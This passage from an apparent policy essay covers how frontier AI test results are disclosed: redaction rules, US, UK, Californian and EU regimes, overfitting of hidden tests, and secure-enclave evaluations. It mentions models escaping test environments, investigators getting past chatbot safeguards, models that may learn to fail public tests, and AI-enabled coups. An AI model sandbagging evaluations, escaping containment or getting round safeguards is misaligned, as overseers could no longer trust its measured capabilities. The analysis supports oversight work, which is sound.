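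METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it hid a serious danger. But a regulator deciding which company to inspect first would want a comparison between companies. A bigger problem is that a company could leave without public disclosure, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined, saw its private report and left.

The new freedom also came from one set of contracts and didn't apply to METR's other work. For example, METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol again needed OpenAI's approval.

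### A narrow right to redact

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that every report by an evaluator working inside a company go to the developer before publication. The developer could redact sensitive information, but only within narrow limits agreed beforehand. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also state whether any redaction was material to the report's conclusions.

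Suppose a draft reports that a model broke out of its test environment in 4 of 10 attempts by exploiting a flaw in a particular piece of software. Under this rule, the developer could withhold the software's name and the description of the flaw until someone had fixed it, but it could not remove the escape rate of 4 in 10. If the developer cut so much that readers could no longer judge how serious the escape was, the evaluator would say so, and a regulator would know to ask for the original.

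Under the proposal, evaluators would report at least once a quarter and list any recommendations the developer had not yet acted on. The developer would make a senior employee responsible for its response and publish a plan stating which recommendations it intended to adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government agency if nobody inside the company dealt with them.

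Developers and evaluators will sometimes disagree about whether a passage is sensitive. For example, a developer could sincerely believe that publishing the number of successful escapes would help attackers. A government tester with security clearance is an obvious candidate to settle such disputes, since it can read the full text. This works only if the tester is free to tell the public that a developer has cut too much.

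### The US testers stop publishing

Until mid-2026, the US centre CAISI published some of its findings. In September 2025, for example, it released a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. As a civilian agency, it could share results with the public and other researchers.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026. About a week later, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in an article the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models for the government's own use. Some officials saw the instruction as part of a struggle over who controls model testing,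 in which Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security agencies to have more say. OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving CAISI's role.

The order set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government asks developers of those models to give it access for up to 30 days before they release them to "trusted partners", the companies and other organisations allowed to use a model early.

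Over the summer, the government forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Because no assessment was published, customers who lost access couldn't check whether the decision was based on a test result.

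An official confirmed on 3 August that the testing framework required by the order was complete but gave no details of its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News covered it again.

By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued four government bodies for the framework. It had requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records, and it sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), subtitled "Very partly", reported that the government soon produced 132 pages. In mid-September the group narrowed its request to the framework's text and three related sets of documents. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*,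 published by The Information, reported that the government then declined to hand over the key documents despite an agreement between the two sides that month.

The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. The fullest account of it is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes 30 records with 60 pages in total, all withheld in full:

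- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority for the framework;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release.

The government cited national security as one reason for withholding the framework and the messages. For the draft order, it instead claimed the protection given to internal deliberations and legal advice. It also argued that the messages contained commercial secrets, because it had drawn up the lists of partners from companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

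In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two anonymous former officials. By then the centre was called CAISSI. It had no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, and it had published no model assessments since the halt. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or mute its findings. Others thought a closer link to the president might bring it more prominence and money. The White House didn't answer the reporters' specific questions about the centre.

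The centre still publishes some material. On 24 November it released draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, and asked for comments by 22 February (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses "SI", for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI). Such guidance could improve everyone's tests, but it doesn't include the government's results from testing particular models.

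### The officials' reasons and the replies

The White House argued that some tests might involve classified information. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* said that even when material is unclassified, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials claimed in the October letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

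If the government builds a cyber test around weaknesses in its own networks, anyone who reads the tasks learns what those weaknesses are. That is a good reason to withhold the tasks, but a much poorer reason to withhold the definition of a covered model or the legal basis for the programme. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes this argument, and accepts that the government should hide details that would help an attacker. It adds that secrecy invites suspicion of favouritism whether the government approves a model or blocks it.

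Allen (2026) puts Protect Democracy's case more strongly in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. He argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. The framework is formally voluntary, but a company that saw the government restrict a competitor's model in the summer may not feel free to refuse.

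Members of Congress have asked both the government and the companies for more information. On 3 August, five Democratic senators requested an unclassified explanation of the policy on restricting models, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They warned that customers who fear sudden restrictions might switch to Chinese models. Congress also began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped. Dozens of members wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic that month about their security incidents. Representative Casar, who led the request, complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither company had disclosed enough.

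The Federation of American Scientists proposes a remedy that would keep the tests classified. Defense Department contract research centres would check the government's assessments. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The public still wouldn't see the results, but someone outside the agencies making the decisions could catch a mistake.

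Another part of the US government has published a conclusion without the method. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, covertly tested whether Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT would help plan attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators got past every platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours and judged the resulting plans largely viable. The public report, released on 18 November, omits the prompts and doesn't attribute detailed findings to particular platforms. It includes the companies' responses, and the office agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms.

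This test measured safeguards rather than capability, and buyers cannot tell from it which product was easiest to misuse. Still, Congress and the public learned that the problem existed and how confident the investigators were.

### What Britain publishes

The UK's AISI has published much more than its American counterpart since June. Its posts on the cyber ranges list the models, the number of attempts and the token budget, and describe what the tests leave out. Outsiders could notice the unexplained difference between its two results for GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones" because these details were public, and they could not have done so if the results had been classified.

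AISI's findings also appear in developers' own documents. In July 2026, Transformer compared the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, and found that they listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. One drawback of CAISI's silence is that readers can't tell whether it found others that the companies didn't mention.

AISI doesn't share its ranges or full transcripts, so outsiders can't repeat the test. It also depends on companies for access to their models, which gives it some reason to be cautious about what it publishes. And a future British government could stop the publications, much as the American government did, because no statute requires them.

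### What the law makes public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new or substantially changed model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

The law allows a developer to redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is fairly close to the rule in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, except that here the developer describes its own redactions.

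California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to these reports.

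SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish transcripts, tasks or details of elicitation, so a company could comply with a few paragraphs for each risk. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A state lawyer could act if a summary contradicts the company's records, provided somebody tells the lawyer what they contain. For that reason, the law also protects certain employees who report a serious danger.

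New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian law closely. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

The European Union asks companies to disclose much more, but mostly in private. A company that has signed the EU Code of Practice sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report gives the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and describes its evaluations, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It also includes available reports from external evaluators. The AI Office can therefore compare an evaluator's report with the developer's conclusions, which few others can do.

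The AI Act requires the Commission and the experts it employs not to disclose trade secrets and other confidential information. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and as far as, this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

| | Public | Government only |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, summaries of risk assessments and their results | Summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports |
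| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | Incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | A summary, where needed | Model Report with samples and external reports |

Under the Code, a company must give the AI Office its Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to the company require them. This exception now looks important because, if the US government classified a test result, an American developer might have to leave it out of the report. European regulators would then know less about the most dangerous models than about others.

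### Who gains from knowing

A finding about a model's abilities is useful to anyone who has to prepare for them, and the people who learn of it first have an advantage over those who learn later. How large an advantage depends on how long they keep it to themselves. If a capability doubles every *T* months and outsiders learn about it *L* months late, insiders know of a model that is

2^(*L*/*T*)

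times as capable as the latest one outsiders know about. At a doubling time of four months, about the recent rate for METR's time horizon, a one-month delay gives a factor of 1.2, a three-month delay 1.7 and a six-month delay 2.8. After a year it would be eight. A 30-day government preview is therefore a small head start by this measure, while a model that a company uses internally for half a year could give it a large one.

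The calculation overstates the advantage when progress is steady, because outsiders can extend the trend themselves. It understates the advantage when a model suddenly gains a new ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, because a trend in the length of software tasks doesn't predict when that will happen.

If only the developer sees the results, nobody else can check its claim that the model is safe or prepare for any danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They worry that a small group could use very capable AI systems to seize power, because the systems could replace the soldiers, officials and experts whose cooperation a coup has always needed. A company's leader or a head of state might get exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or weapons development.

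Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that secrecy makes it easier to seize power. Courts, legislators, rival companies and other parts of the government can block an attempt, but they won't prepare for an ability they have never heard of. The three therefore want developers to share information about what their models can do, and several independent parties to have access to the models. Other people can learn what a model can do from an outside evaluation without having access to the model.

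Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the argument depends on AI systems that can replace people in a very wide range of work. But the same reasoning applies to lesser abuses. A company that knows its model can find unknown flaws in a competitor's software has an advantage the competitor can't guard against. A board that receives only a summary from the chief executive may be in much the same position.

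If only the government knows the results, it can prevent some of these abuses by companies, but it gains power over its citizens. It can use the flaws a model finds to break into phones and networks instead of reporting them to the manufacturers. It can also favour friendly companies when it chooses who may release a model or use one early, and a company treated unfairly would struggle to prove it without seeing how others fared. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's concern about exclusive access applies to heads of state as much as to chief executives. Keeping results within one White House office is closer to the situation they warn about than sharing them with several agencies and a congressional committee.

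The government also gains an advantage over other states. Semafor's *View* suggests that the main use of the American framework is to give the government a head start, which could be valuable for both cyberattack and cyberdefence. Washington may see this as a reason for secrecy, but an ally such as Britain then has to defend its hospitals and power stations against the same model without knowing what it can do.

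Publishing the results to everyone removes these advantages but also informs rivals and attackers. Thieves learn which model is worth stealing, and competitors learn roughly how far they have to go. A competitor may then cut back on safety to get there first, as Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts for close rivals. A detailed report can also reveal some of the hazardous by-products of testing.

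### The best case for secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest just after a tester finds that a model can do something new and dangerous. An attacker can act on the news in a day, while the owners of a vulnerable network may need months to repair it. Even a bare statement that an attack succeeded helps other attackers, who learn from it that the effort is worthwhile. After the United States used the atomic bomb in 1945, every other government knew that one could be built, which had been among the project's most valuable secrets.

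Facts that are harmless separately can also be harmful when combined. After the office that tests new weapons removed its annual reports from public view, a Pentagon official justified the decision by saying that adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). If AI makes it easier to combine harmless facts, a rule that checks each fact separately will allow too much to be disclosed.

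Secrecy may also produce better evidence. When testing is voluntary, a developer may share its worst results with a government that keeps them private, but share nothing if it expects them to be published. A demand for full publication could then leave both the government and the public knowing less. This argument is much weaker where the law compels a developer to disclose, as the AI Act can.

These are reasons to keep some details from the public, often for a limited time, but not from everyone who could challenge the people in charge. Congress, for example, uses the Pentagon's weapons reports when it decides what to fund, and the office that writes them had recently lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. Readers who can no longer see the reports will find it harder to tell whether the remaining staff still do the job properly.

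Nobody can take back a published attack method, so a government has good reason to start with secrecy when the danger is unclear, as long as someone other than the agency holding the secret can decide when the secrecy ends. Congress or a court could decide this for the US framework, but by early November neither had gotten it published.

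## Ways to keep the evidence and limit the feedback

A government can keep a test result from the public and still give every detail to the developer, who is in the best position to use it to build a stronger model. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support "voluntary product improvements", among other things, according to the official statement published on EIN Presswire, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The statement doesn't specify whether that means better safeguards or better models. A tester that holds its own tasks can decide how much detail to give the developer.

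### How much a result can reveal

If a tester can send one of *N* different replies, the reply carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each passed or failed. A verdict on the whole test has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. A total score has 101 possible values, so it carries at most about 6.7 bits. A list of the tasks the model passed has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so it carries at most 100 bits. Transcripts carry far more. Even at one bit per token, a million-token transcript carries a million bits.

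| Sent to the developer | Bits, at most | What the developer loses compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Millions | |
| Result for each task | 100 | The reasons for each failure, and most of its ability to dispute a grade |
| Total score | 6.7 | Which skills make the model dangerous |
| Pass or fail | 1 | How close the model came to the threshold |

The number of bits in a reply measures how much it can reveal, but not how useful it is. A company may delay a release after learning the single bit that its model is over the threshold, while 100 bits about tasks labelled only by number would hardly help it train a model.

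The biggest drawback of short replies is that errors in the test go uncorrected for longer. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because its engineers could read the tasks and the hidden tests. If a government test had similar faults and developers received only a verdict, they could not prove it. An independent reviewer would have to read the transcripts and hear appeals.

A developer also can't fix a danger it doesn't understand. But a tester could send its findings about safeguards in full and return only a verdict on the model's ability to carry out an attack. Some findings will concern both, because a prompt that gets past a filter may also contain a useful attack method.

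### How a hidden test wears out

A test loses value when the developer keeps receiving scores, even if the tasks stay secret. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions that the developer has never seen. The developer submits 100 answer sheets filled in by coin toss and learns the total score of each. It then discards the sheets that scored below 50 and answers each question by majority vote among the rest. The resulting sheet scores about 71 on average, although the developer knows nothing about the subject and would score about 50 on new questions.

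*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this attack and proves that *k* submissions against *n* questions can inflate a score by an amount that grows as √(*k*/*n*). A developer can't get through a simulated cyberattack by guessing at random, but it does choose between checkpoints by their scores, and each choice favours a checkpoint that happened to suit those tasks.

Ordinary reuse of a test often does little harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 entries to a photo-rating contest on the competition site Kaggle and found little sign of inflated scores. But by 2024, about 10,000 scores had been reported against the same 100 private tasks of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, and its organisers acknowledged the risk of inflated scores, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

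Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why short replies protect a test. If the replies so far total *b* bits, the developer can have seen at most 2*ᵇ* different histories. For a model chosen before any results are known, the chance that its score on *n* independent tasks is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²*n*). After *b* bits of feedback, the chance is at most

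2*ᵇ* × 2e^(−2ε²*n*).

The table applies this to a government test used on 20 checkpoints in a row. It shows how many tasks are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every one of the 20 scores is within 20 percentage points of its true value.

| What the developer learns after each checkpoint | Tasks that are enough |
|---|---|
| Nothing until it has chosen all 20 | 84 |
| Pass or fail | 220 |
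| Which of five bands the score is in | 430 |
| Exact total score | 1,830 |
| Result for each task | No number is enough |

The last row follows because each added task adds a bit of information that can leak. For example, if the questions are yes-or-no, one answer sheet with each answer marked right or wrong reveals every correct answer.

These figures assume that the developer tries its hardest to exploit the replies, so a test will usually last longer than they suggest. They also assume that the tasks are independent, which favours the tester. Existing danger tests are far smaller than these sizes. Anthropic's version of Cybench has 35 tasks, and "The Last Ones" is a single range.

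### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests with many entries. It publishes a new score only if the score beats the previous record by more than a set step, η. If *S* is the new score and *R* is the record, the rule is:

- if *S* > *R* + η, publish *S*, rounded to the nearest multiple of η;
- otherwise, publish *R* again.

Small lucky gains therefore never reach the contestant. With a suitable step, the error in the published record is at most of order

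(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3),

and no method can guarantee an error below the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2). The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so it matters much less than in the coin-toss attack. For the accuracy used in the table above, Blum and Hardt's bound requires about 3,500 tasks for 20 submissions and about 6,500 for 10,000. Pass-or-fail verdicts need only 220 tasks for 20 submissions, but about 87,000 for 10,000. A government that tests a few checkpoints should therefore prefer plain verdicts, and the Ladder becomes worthwhile only if developers submit hundreds or thousands.

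A developer may want a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. The Ladder would make it hard to search for one, because every checkpoint that doesn't beat the highest score so far gets the same reply. A developer that had removed a dangerous ability would also get no confirmation, so the regulator would have to keep the exact scores and confirm the improvement separately.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout works by checking claims. An analyst has open access to one set of data and asks whether a result from it also holds on a hidden set. If the two figures are close, the system returns the open-data figure, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden figure with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget, *B*. When the budget reaches zero, the system stops answering. To keep *m* answers within τ of the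 truth with probability 1 − β, the hidden set needs a size of order

[ln(*m*/β)/τ²] × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}.

The first factor is roughly what *m* questions fixed in advance would need, and the second multiplies that requirement because the analyst can react to corrections.

In the main demonstration of the reusable holdout, the data were pure noise, so no method could predict correctly more than 50% of the time. An analyst who reused an ordinary hidden set of 10,000 examples reported an accuracy of more than 63%. The reusable holdout prevented this false result. The proof, however, requires much more data than the demonstration used. With its constants, answering 20 questions to within 20 points on a budget of one would take more than 280,000 tasks.

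A regulator could use the same idea, though without the guarantee. The developer would report its own score on practice tasks, and the government tester would use hidden tasks to confirm or correct it. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version, which a regulator could set to correct the developer's score only when it understates the model's capability.

Separate scores for separate skills weaken this kind of protection, because a model can then set a record in many ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that the necessary test size can grow as √*k* instead of log *k* once the number of criteria reaches roughly log *k*. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, it reached first place on the reused tasks in 49% of trials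 without performing well enough on fresh tasks to merit that rank. The figure rose to 95% when the attacker saw the scores by criterion of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all criteria. They leave open how often this would happen in ordinary development.

Feedback from several sources also adds up. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder needs a test set whose size grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. A developer that gets results on the same hidden tasks from a government tester and two contractors is much like a contestant with three accounts.

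A government that tests every new checkpoint should therefore count its replies and replace the tasks when the total gets too high. By the formula above, one pass-or-fail verdict a week for a year would require about 500 tasks. The government could also reserve some tasks for the release decision, as Kaggle does by basing its final rankings on data not used for the running scores.

### Hidden tasks and new tasks

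*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Thai law, has a public practice set, a hidden test set and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the hidden set if it leaks. Across 13 models, practice and test scores differed by 0.05 points on average and 0.16 at most. If a new model scores much higher on the practice set than on the hidden set, it has probably been trained on the practice questions. A dangerous-capability evaluation should also check for the opposite gap, since a model that scores much lower on public tasks than on hidden ones may have learned to fail the public ones.

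Public tasks quickly become unreliable as tests because models can memorise them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found base models, which have not yet had any fine-tuning, that could reproduce complete test questions with their answers. The US government has begun to hold test data itself. In August 2026, NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets in a sequestered environment, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026). The programme's first subject is image analysis, which has little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

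New tasks may be harder than the old ones, which would make the next model look safer than it is. To correct for this, a tester can include some old tasks in each new set and, if the developer keeps an older model available, run that model on the new tasks. Replacing tasks is also slow. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and a developer that received full transcripts might learn most of what it could from Zero Energy in the first test.

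### Fixing the plan and counting the runs

Before anyone sees a result, a registered test plan records which checkpoint the tester will use, how many attempts to allow, how to score them and what result would cross the threshold. Hong and colleagues registered the main measure in their laboratory trial this way, so readers can distinguish it from the analysis the team chose later.

The plan for a dangerous-capability evaluation can't set every detail in advance, because good elicitation depends on learning from early failures. If testers discover that a model needs a different tool, a rigid plan would force them to report a score they know is too low. They could instead set only the scoring rule, the threshold and a minimum level of effort in advance, and record every later change with its date. A plan can also be so vague that it permits almost any conclusion, so someone outside the developer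 has to read it before testing begins.

A developer that fixes its plan can still register several tests and mention only one. Reporting every run deals with this, and Arena's rule against cancelling tests of public models is a working example. An outside body that holds the only copy of the tasks can count the runs itself. If the developer also has a copy, it can practise privately and start the official count once it knows what the result will be. The parties also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a run, or a disappointing attempt may be recorded as a technical fault.

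### Separating the testers from the trainers

A developer can keep the detailed results away from the staff who would use them to improve the model. The danger-testing team would hold the tasks and transcripts and share neither with the training team. It would send executives a verdict and a risk assessment, and send the safeguards team whatever it needs to fix problems. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating assessors from builders, mainly to protect the assessors' judgement, but the same separation could limit capability feedback.

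MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, uses a similar separation for its AILuminate safety test. Its working groups defined the hazards and violations, while data suppliers wrote the prompts under strict confidentiality and didn't share them broadly with the groups' members.

A wall between the testing and training teams is weaker when both work for the same developer, because they have the same chief executive. Testers may also need the trainers' help to get a new model to perform at its best, and staff who change teams take their knowledge with them. Outsiders can't tell whether the wall is working unless someone, such as an embedded evaluator, checks who opened the evaluation files.

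### Publishing later or in part

*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, publishes its methods and results but keeps the live questions private. Its makers plan to release 10 to 20 sample grammar questions per language, written for the test but never used in scoring. Readers could judge the style and difficulty from these samples without seeing the live questions. A cyber evaluator could do the same with a test network it no longer uses. Releasing even a retired biological-weapons task could be dangerous. Readers would also have to trust that the samples resemble the real questions.

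Delaying feedback can also make it less useful to the developer. If an evaluator holds back transcripts of failed attacks for six months, the developer may have replaced the model before it gets them. The evaluator would still have to send warnings about broken safeguards immediately. The delay achieves little if the developer ran the model on its own computers and kept a copy of every transcript, which it can usually do.

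### Testing where neither side sees the other's secrets

Normally either the evaluator shows the developer its tasks or the developer hands over its model. Both can be avoided by running the test in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose contents the chip encrypts so that even the company running the computer can't read them. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software inside, which both sides check against the code they agreed to. They then upload the encrypted model and tasks. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they chose, and everything inside disappears when it shuts down.

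*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this purpose. In place of real secrets, the three organisations used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took only about one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

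CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to develop confidential evaluation methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) mentions national security among the reasons for confidentiality, but its example uses are measuring effects on the workforce and productivity. It doesn't announce a test of any particular model.

The first trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect took place in August. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it on its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Google DeepMind could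 not see the prompts or responses.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present the privacy on both sides as something the technology can verify. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their technical report, *Double Blind Evals*. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. The protection is supposed to hold unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud provider and the model's owner were both part of Google. An evaluator worried about Google would want someone else to run the computer and check the fingerprint.

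The trial used a small model on a single graphics chip and a set of prompts. The largest models need many chips, and Trask and colleagues list a multi-chip setup as the next step. A cyber range would be harder still, because the model needs a whole network to attack and the enclave has to block every connection to the outside. Even a perfect enclave hides only the tasks and the model. If it returns an exact score for every checkpoint, the repeated feedback will make the test less useful as evidence, as it would outside an enclave.

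### One model under two regimes

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer's model, Kestrel, can solve at least half of 100 cyberattack tasks. The numbers are invented.

In the first regime, the developer holds the tests and the results. It tests 12 checkpoints during training and learns from the transcripts that Kestrel often forgets passwords it has already stolen. The training team writes 500 exercises to correct this. The final checkpoint solves 64 tasks with the developer's best tools and 43 with basic ones. In its safety report, the developer gives only the lower score, accurately describes the basic tools and concludes that Kestrel is below the threshold.

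In the second regime, an outside body holds the tasks, registers its plan and tests the final checkpoint once with good tools. Kestrel solves 60 tasks. An independent reviewer reads the transcripts, finds that four of the successes used a shortcut that wouldn't exist in a real network, and corrects the score to 56. The outside body tells the developer only that Kestrel is over the threshold for network intrusion, and the developer restricts access to the model.

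| | Developer holds tests and results | Outside body holds tests and returns limited findings |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows | The score of 43 and the basic tools behind it, but not the 64 or the 12 earlier checkpoints | The corrected score of 56, the plan, the number of runs and the transcripts |
| Developer knows | Both scores, every transcript and the cause of a common failure | The verdict and the type of danger, plus anything it finds in its own tests |
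| Public knows | The 43 and the claim that Kestrel is below the threshold | The verdict, the method and the number of runs |

Under the second regime, the developer can still discover the password problem on its own, but it won't learn about the problem from the outside test.

It also depends heavily on the reviewer. If 12 of the 60 successes had used the shortcut and the reviewer had missed them all, the correct score would have been 48 and the verdict would have been wrong. In the first regime, the developer's engineers could have found the mistake by reading the transcripts. In the second, the developer would see only the one-bit verdict, so it would need the right to a second reviewer who can read everything and must answer before the planned release date.
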